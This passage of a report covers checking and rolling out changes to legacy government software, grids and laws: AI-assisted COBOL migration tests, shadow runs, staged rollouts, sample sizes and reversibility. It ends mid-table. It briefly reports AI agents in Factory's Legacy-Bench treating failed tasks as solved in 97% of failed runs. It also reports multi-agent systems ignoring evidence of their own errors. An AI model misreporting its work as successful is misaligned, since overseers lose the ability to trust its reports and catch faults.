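Models have improved quickly at this work. *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test* (Smith, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newest models mostly pass the company's own COBOL migration tests, but cautions that preserving business rules and arithmetic precision in production is harder than translating code. On the Vals AI benchmark, a quarter of which is COBOL, the best model in late October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 69.8% of the hidden tests. Perfect scores were very rare. In the modern-language part of the benchmark, only Claude Fable 5 fully reproduced any program's tested behavior, and it did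 so in 6 of 120 attempts.

#### How hard the tests are

*SEDCoT* (Entin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested four small, older models, including GPT-4o-mini, on translating 319 COBOL programs into C. The programs had a median length of 32 lines. The researchers made about 500 tests for each program by altering a sample input, for example by shuffling its characters or inserting non-printing ones. No translation passed all its tests. With the full repair system, the models' translations passed an average of 58% to 72% of the tests.

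One fault came from values that COBOL sets automatically. A COBOL program that compares two typed words treats them as equal if the user types nothing, because both start out blank. But in a C program, the words may start with whatever was already in memory, unless the programmer sets them.

Newer models would probably do better, and a benefits office may reject strange inputs before they reach the payment program. But the tests ran 88.42% of the statements in the programs and only 52.97% of the branches, so a translation that passed all 500 could still have been wrong in much of the code.

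An agency could avoid many of these faults by translating with fixed rules instead of a language model. The study got its correct answers from GnuCOBOL, a compiler that does this. But GnuCOBOL turned a simple program that a person could write in about 20 lines of C into 283 lines plus two supporting files. Code like that is hard to maintain, which is usually why agencies replace COBOL.

#### Planting faults

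Ferenczi and colleagues at American Express translated a much larger COBOL program of 33,429 lines. They had no test data, so AI agents invented 849 complete cases. Each case has starting values and a "tape", which lists in order the replies that databases and other outside systems would give. A case counted only if the COBOL program behaved the same way in a second run from a fresh start.

The cases ran 78.1% of the program's branches. During the project they exposed 61 defects in the Java version, and after repairs it matched the COBOL version on all 849 cases. To check how reliable this result was, the researchers then planted 450 faults in the Java version, one at a time, and reran the cases that reached each fault. The cases caught 47.6% of the faults. The table shows some of the results for faults in code that the cases reached.

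| Planted fault | Caught |
|---|---|
| Deleted an instruction that writes a record | 43 of 43 |
| Deleted a call to another part of the program | 40 of 40 |
| Reversed a condition | 39 of 42 |
| Changed a comparison, such as "less than" | 22 of 43 |
| Changed the handling of a number's sign | 6 of 37 |
| Changed rounding or precision | 0 of 35 |

The cases missed the rounding faults because their invented values rarely fell where rounding makes a difference. A shadow run on real payments would probably catch many such faults on the first day. US law rounds a monthly Social Security payment down to a whole dollar, so someone due $1,847.60 receives $1,847. A translation that rounded to the nearest dollar would overpay about half of all recipients by a dollar, costing roughly $35 million a month. An agency needs both kinds of test, because live inputs expose common faults quickly and invented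 cases can reach code that live inputs seldom use.

Ferenczi and colleagues say their method doesn't guarantee that the two programs will behave the same in production, or in any respect they didn't compare. They used only runs that ended successfully, so they didn't test error handling, and they didn't compare the contents of some records the programs wrote. They also compiled the COBOL with GnuCOBOL, which may differ from the original mainframe's compiler.

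### Proving that two programs match

A proof would avoid the gaps that these tests left. *IRONPROOF* (Blain, 2026) describes a tool that translates COBOL into Python by fixed rules and then turns both programs into formulas. Software called a solver searches for an input that would make the two programs' results differ. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the programs are equivalent, as far as the formulas describe them. Blain works for Ironproof, which develops the tool, and declares a financial interest in it.

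Blain gives a simplified tax example that shows why a proof is attractive. The COBOL program charges 24% on an income of up to $191,950, including that exact amount, and 32% on anything higher. Someone translates "up to" as "below". Tests with incomes of $30,000, $75,000 and $150,000 all pass, but at exactly $191,950 the new program charges $61,424 instead of $46,068. The solver finds this input directly, while a shadow run would reveal the error only if a taxpayer had exactly that income.

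The tool can handle only a small part of real COBOL. Of 2,345 test programs, 1,563 had no output it could express as a formula, because they relied on things like loops, files or databases. It proved 606 of the other 782, or 77.5%. The rate fell to 52.6% for programs that Blain hadn't written. Most of the proved programs take no input, so running each one once would have checked it just as well. Only 14 proofs covered a range of inputs that affected the result. On two public business applications, the tool couldn't model any complete program.

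Blain also used GnuCOBOL, a working COBOL system, to check some proofs from an earlier version of the tool. In August 2026, that version had proved that 49 independently written programs, all of which could be run from start to finish, were equivalent to their Python translations. When Blain ran them, 24 gave different results from the translations, mainly because the formulas allow numbers of any size, while a COBOL field holds a fixed number of digits. If a program stores 105 in a two-digit field, COBOL keeps 05 and Python keeps 105. Blain hasn't repeated the comparison on the current version. These results deserve more weight than the 77.5% because they count against a product that Blain has an interest in.

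In *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025), Froimovich, Gal and colleagues at IBM judged formal proof impractical for their own COBOL-to-Java translator, for two reasons. No general procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they are equivalent. Existing tools can decide particular cases, but they can't handle the large differences between COBOL and Java. Neither reason rules out proofs for short calculations such as a tax table, where exact boundaries matter most.

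Froimovich and colleagues also explain why it is hard to test whole programs early on. Their translator works on one COBOL paragraph (a named block of code) at a time. If it gets each paragraph right 90% of the time, a program of ten paragraphs has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of being entirely right, and a failure doesn't show which paragraph caused it. They therefore combine narrow automatic checks with a language model that judges each translation, though they consider such judges more error-prone than human experts.

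### Tests and new functions written by AI

Entin and colleagues also measured how well a model's own tests expose its mistakes. They had their models repair translations with two kinds of tests, some written by the models and others generated by symbolic execution, a technique that works out mathematically which inputs lead down each path through a program. They then scored the repaired translations on the 500 separate tests per program.

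Translations repaired with the models' own tests passed 49–55% of the separate tests, while those repaired with symbolic execution passed 59–66%. The models' tests had run slightly more of the branches, so a reviewer who looked only at branch coverage would have chosen the worse tests. The models' tests tended to use ordinary inputs, which can run a faulty line without exposing the fault.

An agent's own report of success is a weak check. In Factory's *Legacy-Bench*, a test of AI agents on old programming languages, agents treated the task as solved in 97% of the runs they failed. Factory designed the test and sells coding agents, and newer models may be better at noticing their failures.

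The old program has no output for new functions, but its existing output can sometimes still help to check them. Suppose a new law adds $10 a month to every pension paid to someone over 80. The shadow run should then show a difference of exactly $10 for each of those pensions and none for the others. Metamorphic testing similarly checks whether several results have the right relation to each other, but it finds only violations of relations someone thought to check.

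For an entirely new benefit, people have to work out the correct answers by hand, and they can misread the law just as they can when encoding a new bill. An agency can limit this problem by translating the old program faithfully first and adding new functions later. If an AI does both at once, reviewers may dismiss a real fault as an intended change.

### The Social Security Administration

SSA would need one of the largest shadow runs of this kind. It pays more than 72 million people, according to *Written Testimony* by Anderson (2026), an official in its inspector general's office. As of 2016, its systems contained more than 60 million lines of COBOL, nearly 1,800 times as many lines as the American Express program.

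Reported plans for replacing this code vary widely. In March 2025, *DOGE Plans to Rebuild SSA Codebase in Months*, republished by Reader Supported News, described a plan by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, to rebuild the code within months. A month later, Insurance Journal reported that SSA planned to upgrade its COBOL using AI over three years, for about $1 billion. That report relied on one unnamed person, and SSA didn't comment. A schedule of months would leave no time for a shadow run to cover every event in the calendar year, although replaying archived inputs could fill some of the gap.

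It is unclear how far the work has come. Anderson's testimony from June 2026 doesn't mention a COBOL replacement, though it does report that SSA has cut the number of unimplemented inspector general recommendations from 265 to 137 since May 2025. But GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), also from June, reports that SSA had implemented none of the three recommendations GAO made a priority in May 2025, and it lists the management of IT investments among the areas that need attention.

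Other agencies' experience suggests that such projects are slow. By February 2025, agencies had finished replacing three of the ten old systems that GAO singled out in 2019, according to GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025).

The Social Security Administration estimates that it made $11.3 billion in improper payments in fiscal year 2025, including $9.3 billion in overpayments. Many such errors come from late or missing information about recipients. If the old software also causes some, a new system that matched it perfectly would repeat them.

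### Systems that respond to each decision

A pension program's output hardly affects its next input, but each decision on a power grid changes the conditions for the next one. Suppose a new AI tool runs in shadow mode in a control room. It recommends splitting a substation, but the operators pay a power station to reduce its output instead. The log records what happened after the operators' choice, but not what would have happened under the tool's recommendation. An hour later, the tool is advising on a grid in a different state from the one its earlier advice would have produced.

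A shadow run can still show whether the tool receives its data correctly and finishes in time. It can also show how often the tool agrees with the operators, provided they can't see its advice. But agreement doesn't measure the tool's quality. The tool is worth having only if it is sometimes right when the operators are wrong, and the log has no results for those cases.

#### Reweighting past decisions

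Statisticians can partly fill this gap by giving more weight to past decisions that the new tool would make more often. This is the importance-weighted estimate:

estimated average outcome = (1/n) Σ yᵢ × π_new(aᵢ | sᵢ) / π_old(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the outcome of decision i, aᵢ is the action the operators took, and sᵢ is the condition of the grid at the time. π_old is the probability that the operators would take that action in that condition, and π_new is the probability that the tool would.

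For example, a log covers 100 congested evenings with similar conditions.

| Action | Evenings | Average cost | Operators' probability | Tool's probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay power stations | 80 | €50,000 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Switch at substation A | 20 | €20,000 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 |

The operators' average cost was €44,000 an evening. The tool has never controlled the grid, but its estimated average cost is (80 × 0.5 × 50,000 + 20 × 3 × 20,000) / 100, or €32,000, so it appears that it would save €12,000 an evening.

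Suppose instead that the tool would switch at substation A on only 30% of evenings, and on another 30% would split substation B, which no operator has ever done. The weight for splitting B would be 0.3 divided by zero, but the calculation leaves it out because the log has no evening to apply it to. The estimate is (80 × 0.5 × 50,000 + 20 × 1.5 × 20,000) / 100, or €26,000. The tool now looks even cheaper, because the estimate includes no cost for splitting B and would be the same even if splitting B caused a blackout every time.

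The problem shows up in the average weight, which should be close to 1 but is 0.7 here because 30% of the tool's decisions have no counterpart in the log. Dividing €26,000 by 0.7 gives about €37,000, but this assumes, without evidence from the log, that splitting substation B costs as much on average as the tool's other actions.

The same problem arises in a milder form when operators took an action only rarely. If they took it on one evening in 100 and the tool would take it every time, the whole estimate depends on that one evening. The weights multiply across the steps of a plan, so a plan with ten steps, each with a weight of 2, has a weight of 1,024.

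Operators also don't choose at random. If they switched at substation A only on mild evenings, the log has no data on what switching there does on a severe one. Many operators follow written procedures that prescribe one action for each situation, so the probability of their taking any other action is zero. Blackouts are so rare that a short log can't give a precise estimate of their risk. By the rule of three, 100 evenings without a blackout show only that the risk is below about 3% an evening.

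Engineers therefore have to go back to simulation for new switching actions. They can take the grid's recorded state from when the tool made each recommendation and run a full AC power-flow calculation on the recommended action. The calculation starts from real data, but the effects of the action are still simulated.

#### Calculating under two sets of rules

Bank regulators use parallel calculation before they change capital rules, which set how much of a bank's funding must come from its owners so that it can absorb losses. Before letting the largest US banks use their own risk models to calculate required capital, regulators made them calculate it under both the old and the new rules for at least four quarters, and only the old result was binding. Parallel calculation checks that the banks' data and software work, and shows how much capital the new rules would require for their existing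 loans.

But banks choose their loans partly because of the rules. Suppose a bank has €1 billion in mortgages and €1 billion in business loans, and must hold capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted loans. The old rule counts mortgages at 50% of their value, the new rule counts them at 35%, and both count business loans at 100%.

| Rule and loans | Risk-weighted loans | Required capital |
|---|---|---|
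| Old rule, current loans | €1,500 million | €120 million |
| New rule, current loans | €1,350 million | €108 million |
| New rule, after €500 million moves into mortgages | €1,025 million | €82 million |

The parallel calculation would predict a capital requirement of €108 million. But once the new rule took effect, mortgages would need less capital, so the bank might move €500 million into them. It would then need only €82 million in capital for the same total lending. Reweighting old records wouldn't have predicted this, because no bank had yet chosen its loans under the new rule.

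## Introducing a change in stages

A staged rollout applies a change to a small part of the live system first. Because the change takes real effect there, unlike in a parallel calculation, the rollout can show how people respond. For example, if a regulator applied a new capital rule to a few banks, it could see whether they moved their lending into mortgages. But any harm in the first stage falls on real people.

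### The procedure

Suppose a pension agency wants to start paying real pensions with a new program that has passed a shadow run. The agency first chooses a small group, perhaps 1% of pensioners. People with simple cases are the safest choice, but they reveal the least about how the program will handle everyone else. Britain started Universal Credit, a benefit that replaced six others, in one town in April 2013 and admitted only single jobseekers without children. A smooth start couldn't show how the system would handle childcare costs. A random group is riskier but more representative of the people who will follow.

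Before the rollout starts, the agency then writes down its stopping rules: what it will measure, how bad a result would halt the rollout, and who has the authority to halt it. It sets these rules early because people who have worked on a project for years tend to find innocent explanations for bad results. Next, it waits at least as long as the slowest harm it is looking for would take to appear. A wrong payment might be noticed within a month, but a wrong annual increase can take a year.

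After the wait, the agency compares the first group with pensioners still on the old program over the same period. Comparing the group with its own results a month earlier would be less reliable, because complaints may rise every January regardless of the program. If the results are acceptable, the agency extends the new program in steps, for example to 10% of pensioners, then 50%, then everyone. If they aren't, it needs a way to return the first group to the old program and correct what went wrong, though this isn't always possible.

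Introducing a change in stages reduces the number of people a serious fault harms. If a new program failed to pay one in ten of 70 million pensioners, starting with 1% of them would leave 70,000 people unpaid instead of 7 million. *Deploy to a production environment*, part of an Australian government standard for AI systems, requires agencies to phase in new versions. They can split the work between the old and new versions or start with some users.

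### Staging a law

A pilot applies a rule to a few places or people for a limited time. In 2017 and 2018, Finland paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month whether or not they found work, and compared them with people on ordinary unemployment benefits.

Under phased commencement, a law that parliament has passed takes effect at different times for different groups or areas, as with Universal Credit in Britain. Parliament has already decided to extend the law, so a bad first stage is more likely to delay the later stages than to cancel them. Pilots can also come under pressure to expand. France began a three-year trial of an in-work benefit in some départements in 2007 and extended it to the whole country in 2009, before the trial was due to end.

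An expiry clause, or sunset clause, makes a law lapse on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The law usually applies to everyone from the start, so there is no unaffected group for comparison, and legislators may choose the date for reasons other than testing the law. The US Congress set its 2001 tax cuts to expire at the end of 2010 mainly to satisfy budget rules. It then extended them for two years and made most of them permanent in January 2013.

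Randomized phase-in, in which a lottery decides who goes first, gives the best evidence. Mexico did this with Progresa, which paid poor families whose children attended school and had health checks. Of the 506 villages in the evaluation, 320 joined in 1998 and the other 186 about a year and a half later. Until then, researchers could attribute differences between the two sets of villages to the program. The comparison ends when the last group joins, so it can't measure effects that take longer than that to appear.

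### Staging a change to a grid

A grid operator can change one region or one type of device at a time. For example, it can install new software on one manufacturer's solar inverters, or try a switching tool on a small area first, as TenneT did with nine substations. A switching plan is harder to divide because, as Westerbeck and colleagues found, some of its actions may be safe only in combination.

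The wait can also be long. A protective relay acts only during a fault. If an operator changes the relay settings at five substations, and each has a relevant fault once every two years, the operator can expect an average of 0.2 faults in a month. A month without trouble would therefore be almost no evidence that the new settings work.

### How many cases a stage needs

To compare the error rates of two equally large groups, statisticians work out the number of cases they need with

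n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of cases in each group, p₁ is the old error rate and p₂ is the new one. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test will show a difference 5% of the time when the rates are equal. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test will detect a real change from p₁ to p₂ 80% of the time.

| Old error rate | New error rate | Cases needed in each group |
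|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 | 10,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 in 10,000 | 16.5 million |

A first stage of 10,000 cases is far too small to detect a doubling of the error rate from 1 to 2 in 10,000. It would contain one error on average if the change were harmless and two if the change doubled the rate. An agency that stopped the rollout at two or more errors would stop 26% of harmless changes and still let through 41% of those that double the rate. If it stopped only at four or more, it would stop 2% of harmless changes but let through 86% of the harmful ones.

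The US Social Security Administration could detect a doubling by moving 1% of its payments, about 700,000 a month. A state program with 100,000 recipients couldn't detect a doubling in a month even if it moved half of its recipients.

These figures also assume that the agency learns of every error. If it learns of only one in five during the wait, both observed error rates fall to a fifth and the agency needs about 1.2 million cases in each group.

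Pilots often move whole offices instead of individual people, and cases in the same office have staff and habits in common. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of cases in each office and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same office. With 1,000 cases per office and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is about 11, and the agency needs 2.6 million cases in each group.

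Staff will probably want to check the results before the wait is over. If they run the 5% test ten times as the data come in, they will get at least one false alarm about 19% of the time, so each check needs a stricter threshold.

### Harm that appears late

Canada replaced the pay system for 290,000 federal employees in two waves and started the second before it understood the results of the first. The new system, Phoenix, had to apply more than 80,000 pay rules. The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) reports that the project's executives had planned a pilot with one department but cancelled it in June 2015 because Phoenix was unstable and had major defects, and they had no time to reschedule the pilot without delaying the launch.

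To save money, the executives had also cut the planned gap between the waves from seven months to two. Phoenix started paying the staff of 34 departments and agencies on 24 February 2016 and the staff of the other 67 on 21 April. Two weeks before the launch, the consulting firm Gartner had recommended starting with a few departments with less complicated pay and running the old system in parallel. PIPSC, a union of federal professionals, asked the minister to postpone the April wave until the government had fixed the pay problems that the union's members were reporting.

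Problems of this kind build up slowly. Most changes to an employee's pay were supposed to take about 30 days, so the eight weeks between the waves were too short for two such cycles. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017), the center that handled pay for 46 of the departments and agencies had about 95,600 outstanding pay requests just before the launch, 206,200 at the end of April 2016 and 494,500 by June 2017. The department in charge took four months to recognize that the problems were serious. If it had kept the seven-month gap, it would probably have recognized this about three months before the second wave.

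The department didn't track pay errors, so it had no error rate to use in a stopping rule. A larger first wave wouldn't have helped, because the errors were common enough to find in a small sample. In the auditors' sample, about 30% of employees had a pay error in April 2016, and 51% did a year later. At a rate of 30%, a random check of 20 payslips has more than a 99.9% chance of finding at least one error.

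The new software caused only part of the backlog. Outstanding requests had already more than doubled in the year before the launch, as departments transferred their pay work to the new center and many experienced staff chose not to move there. A longer first stage would have helped auditors separate the effects of the software from those of the move, because at least 12 of the departments using the center would still have been on the old software.

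Gartner's advice would have limited the damage, but starting with a group with simple pay would have hidden a weakness until a later stage. Phoenix couldn't automatically apply the shift rules for groups such as nurses and prison officers, who make up almost 10% of federal staff.

Canada now plans to replace Phoenix with a system called Dayforce. The Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2025) describes pilot departments and parallel tests that compare gross and net pay in the two systems. Given Phoenix's record of errors, a mismatch could be an error in either system. In January 2026 the department cut three years from the schedule, partly to avoid running two pay systems side by side for several years. The current Auditor General warned in *Opening Statement of Karen Hogan, Auditor General of Canada* that the shorter schedule leaves much less time to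 fix existing errors before they pass into the new system. More than 233,000 pay transactions were still unresolved in September 2025.

### Code that no stage ran

On 29 May 2025, Google added a feature to Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to its cloud services is authorized and within quota. Engineers rolled out the code region by region and saw no problems, because the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and none occurred during the rollout.

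Google made such a change on 12 June and mistakenly left some fields blank. Its systems copied the new policy around the world within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blanks, and Service Control crashed in every region. According to Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), which reproduces Google's incident report, engineers had used an off switch to disable the faulty part everywhere within 40 minutes. One large region still took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover, because so many copies of the program restarted at once that they overloaded their shared database.

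Google had introduced the code in stages, but not the data that triggered it. The ordinary requests the new code handled in those two weeks tested only the parts of it that they ran, so applying the rule of three to them would have been misleading, however many there were. Similarly, a government agency may introduce new benefits software one office at a time, but a new table of benefit rates can reach every office on the same night.

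Google said it would copy such data gradually and put new features behind switches that are off by default. Engineers can then turn a feature on in a few places and watch what happens. An agency can also trigger the rare event deliberately during the first stage, for example by applying an invented mid-year rate change to a handful of test accounts.

### Changes that skip the stages

The security company CrowdStrike says it released new versions of its software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. But it didn't stage the small content updates that define the suspicious behavior the software looks for. It sends these out quickly to keep up with new attacks. On 19 July 2024, one of them crashed Windows computers around the world. Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024) reports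 that it affected 8.5 million devices, all of which had received it within a 78-minute period.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the template for this kind of update, which had 21 fields, and the software, which supplied only 20 values. Several earlier updates caused no trouble because they accepted anything in the last field, so the software never tried to read a value there. The July update was the first to require a particular value in that field, and computers crashed when the software tried to read the missing value. The program that checked updates before release was also built for 21 values, so it didn't catch the mismatch.

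The earlier successes were therefore poor evidence about this update. The crashes came so quickly that even a brief first stage would probably have exposed the fault. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the affected devices, about 85,000 would have crashed. It now sends each content update to a small group first, waits to gather data, and then either moves to a larger group or withdraws the update. Customers can also choose when and where to install these updates.

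A government can leave the same kind of gap by exempting emergency regulations or annual rate tables from staging. A supplier's automatic update to an AI model can also introduce an unstaged change. *Deploy to a production environment* tells agencies to understand the implications of such updates, including whether they can disable them.

### When the groups affect each other

Comparing two groups works only if the change does not affect the untreated group. Suppose an agency coaches half of the 200 jobseekers in a town with 100 vacancies. Sixty of the coached people find work, and 40 of the others do. Coaching seems to raise the chance of finding work by 20 percentage points, but it has only changed who gets the jobs. If the agency coached everyone, 100 people would still find work.

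The economist Bruno Crépon and colleagues found this kind of interference in a 2013 study in France. They randomly varied the share of eligible young jobseekers who received help across 235 local areas, from none to all. They could then compare jobseekers without help in areas where many others received it with jobseekers in areas where nobody did. Those who received help gained partly at the expense of those who didn't.

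Interference can also hide harm. If a new payment program slows a database it shares with the old program, both groups' payments arrive late and the comparison shows no difference. On a grid, a switching change in one region can overload a line in a neighboring region, and an operator who watches only the first region will miss the overload. Reviewers can reduce this risk by also comparing each group's results with its results from before the change.

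### Effects that exist only at full scale

A housing benefit for 500 families in a large city won't noticeably raise rents, but the same benefit for every tenant might, and landlords would then keep part of the money. Migration can also make a pilot look worse than the full scheme would be. If one town pays a higher benefit than its neighbors, people may move there to claim it, but they would have no reason to move if every town paid the same.

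Germany's electricity grid developed a problem that appeared only at scale. Technical rules required small solar systems to disconnect if the grid's frequency rose from its normal 50 hertz to 50.2. The rule was harmless while there were few systems. By about 2011, Germans had installed so many that a simultaneous disconnection would have removed far more power than the 3,000 MW that operators across continental Europe kept in reserve for sudden losses. Germany then ordered new settings for more than 300,000 systems. A simulation of a grid with a million systems could have revealed the problem, which a trial with a few thousand was too small to show.

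### Unequal treatment

During a staged rollout, people in identical circumstances can have different legal rights. A widow in a pilot district may receive €50 a month more than a widow across the district boundary, or lose a benefit that her neighbor keeps. Critics object that the law should treat like cases alike. They also point out that citizens usually can't refuse a law the way patients can refuse to join a medical trial. For example, the Finns selected for the basic income trial had to take part.

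Defenders of experimental legislation reply that the inequality is temporary and that the alternative is to apply an untested rule to everybody. If an agency can't serve everyone at once, choosing who goes first by lottery at least rules out favoritism. Ordinary laws make similar distinctions. Some pension rules, for example, apply only to people born after a certain date. The law professors Michael Abramowicz, Ian Ayres and Yair Listokin argued in 2011 that governments should test laws in randomized trials, much as doctors test treatments. France amended its constitution in 2003 to allow experimental provisions with a limited purpose and duration.

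These replies are more convincing for benefits than for burdens. Few people would accept a lottery that decided who faced a longer prison sentence. The defense also depends on learning something from the experiment. A first stage that is too small to detect the harm in question treats people unequally while producing very little useful evidence.

### Many rollouts at once

Staging is easiest when an agency makes few changes, but AI systems can propose many. If an agency introduces 500 changes a year and waits two weeks after each, about 19 will be in their waiting period at any time. When complaints rise, any of the 19, or a combination of them, could be the cause.

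Finding the cause is even harder if every change starts in the same place, such as a region the agency favors for its simple cases and patient staff. All 19 changes then apply to the same people, and no comparison can separate their effects. Drawing a new random group for each change solves much of this problem. Staff can then compare people who have a particular change with people who don't, and the other changes roughly balance out between the two groups.

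Random groups are less useful for finding harmful combinations of changes. Nineteen changes form 171 pairs, and if each change reaches a random 1% of cases, only one case in 10,000 will get both changes in a given pair.

False alarms add up as well. If 10 of the 500 changes double the error rate and the agency has enough cases for 80% power, it would catch about eight of them. But a 5% test would also wrongly show an increase in errors for about 2.5% of the harmless changes and a decrease for another 2.5%, so the agency would get about 12 false alarms. Staff who learn that most alarms are false may start to ignore them.

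### Urgent fixes

AI also finds security flaws, which gives organizations a reason to cut the waiting time so they can fix a flaw before attackers use it. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a series of outages between 11 and 17 November that affected Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and others. A fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped US flights for more than four hours. The government and several of the companies said there was no evidence that the outages had a common cause or that a cyberattack caused them.

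One of the outages does have a reported connection to AI. AI had helped find flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, which led to urgent calls for updates. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said some systems did not come back up as expected after this patching, including those at the National Security Agency. The agency said its network went offline during scheduled routine maintenance. Even if Clayton is right, AI is only known to have helped find the flaws, and the outage came from the way people patched them.

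Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage, which it traced partly to a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun deploying over the summer. The defect took months to do any harm, so waiting a few weeks would probably not have revealed it.

How long to delay an urgent fix should depend on the risk of an attack and the risk of a bad patch. Suppose an unpatched system has a 2% chance of a break-in each day, and the patch has a 3% chance of causing an outage that does as much harm as a break-in. Suppose also that a half-day trial on a few machines would reveal half of bad patches, and a two-day trial would reveal four-fifths.

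| Wait before patching everything | Risk of a break-in | Risk of an outage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Half a day | 1% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Two days | 4% | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The half-day trial is the best of the three, and the two-day trial is worse than no trial. If attackers also used AI and the daily risk rose to 4%, the half-day trial's total risk would be 3.5% and immediate patching would be safer. But a one-hour trial would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the risk of a break-in and would probably be long enough to reveal a fault like CrowdStrike's.

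## Establishing whether a change can be undone

Even a two-day trial before full release will let some bad changes through. The harm these changes do depends largely on whether anyone can reverse them. In a reversibility analysis, reviewers list the change's effects, then estimate how fast staff could undo each one and what that would cost.

### Exact reversal, compensation and irreversible effects

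Researchers in automated planning call an action reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the earlier state (Kang, Cho and colleagues, *POLAR*, 2026). In practice, whoever is undoing the change must be able to take those actions. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into four classes, which also fit changes to laws, grids and government software.

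| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a pensioner's file |
| Reversible | Another action cancels it exactly | Opening a switch that operators can close again |
| Compensable | No exact inverse exists, but a further action leads to an acceptable result at some cost | Overpaying someone by $100 and recovering it |
| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Publishing taxpayers' private records |

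One change can have effects in several classes. Suppose a new pension program pays a widow $200 too little in March. Engineers can switch back to the old program, which is an exact reversal, and the agency can send her the missing $200 in April, which is compensation. But if she missed her rent and lost her home, the $200 won't get it back. Reviewers should therefore judge a change by its worst effect. Kang and colleagues' tool similarly scores each step of a possible undo from 0 to 1 and gives the whole sequence the lowest of those scores.

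*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements for exact restoration: someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is undoing the change already has the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state. An agency can usually meet the first two for its own software. A new law fails the third almost as soon as it takes effect, because people start acting on it.

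### The time available

An undo prevents serious harm only if staff finish it in time:

time to detect + time to undo < time to serious harm

Suppose a switching action overloads a power line that can carry the extra current for 20 minutes. An alarm sounds after one minute, the operator takes five minutes to confirm the cause, and reversing the switch takes two. The total is eight minutes, which leaves 12 to spare.

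In the Iberian blackout, by contrast, less than half a minute passed between the first large disconnection and the loss of the last link to France. Nobody could have reversed anything by hand in that time, even though each switch was easy to operate. Restoring power took up to 16 hours in parts of Spain. After a collapse, operators can't just reset the switches, because they have to restart power stations, many of which need outside power, and reconnect lines and customers a few at a time to keep supply and demand in balance.

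A harmful change to a benefits or payroll system usually takes longer to detect than to undo. Canada's government took four months to recognize that its Phoenix pay system had serious problems, so being able to restore the old system in a minute would have made little difference. Harm takes even longer to detect if the change also deletes the reports that would reveal it.

AI agents often fail to act on evidence of their own errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model analyze 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty information or plan. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents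 recover.

### What the ability to undo is worth

Suppose a proposed change has a 60% chance of gaining 10 and a 40% chance of losing 12, in millions of dollars. If the change is permanent, its expected value is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2

Now suppose the agency detects every bad result and can undo it for a total loss of 2, which covers both the cost of the undo and the harm done before it. The change is then worth

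0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2

If the agency detects only half of the bad results, the change is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 − 0.2 × 12 = 3.2

The ability to undo the change is therefore worth 4 if the agency detects every bad result and 2 if it misses half of them. The agency could reasonably spend up to that much to preserve that ability, for example by keeping the old program ready to run.

Reversibility also affects which proposals are worth accepting. With these gains and losses, a permanent change is worth making only if its chance of success is above 55%, compared with 17% for a change that the agency can reliably undo. An agency with many speculative AI proposals could therefore try many more of them if it could reverse the failures, although the people affected would still bear the harm done before each reversal.

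Economists have studied the related question of whether to wait before doing something irreversible. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be. They showed that because preserving it keeps both options open and developing it does not, the case for waiting is stronger if the decision-maker expects to learn more. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

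Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that in Arrow and Fisher's model, information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Suppose a government could wait a year and learn for certain from a neighboring country whether the change above would work. If waiting reduced the gain from 10 to 9, the government's expected gain would be 0.6 × 9, or 5.4, because it would go ahead only if the news were good. Making a permanent change today has an expected gain of only 1.2. But if the only way to learn is to try the change, the government learns nothing by waiting and would do better to look for a version it can undo.

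### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state. If a change goes wrong, engineers can restore the copy, but they may also erase legitimate work done since they saved it.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file. In some tests, another writer had edited the file after the agent. They ran the tests on four versions of the file and got the same results for all four.

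| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole saved file | Restore only if nobody has edited it since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further edits | Worked | Worked | Worked |
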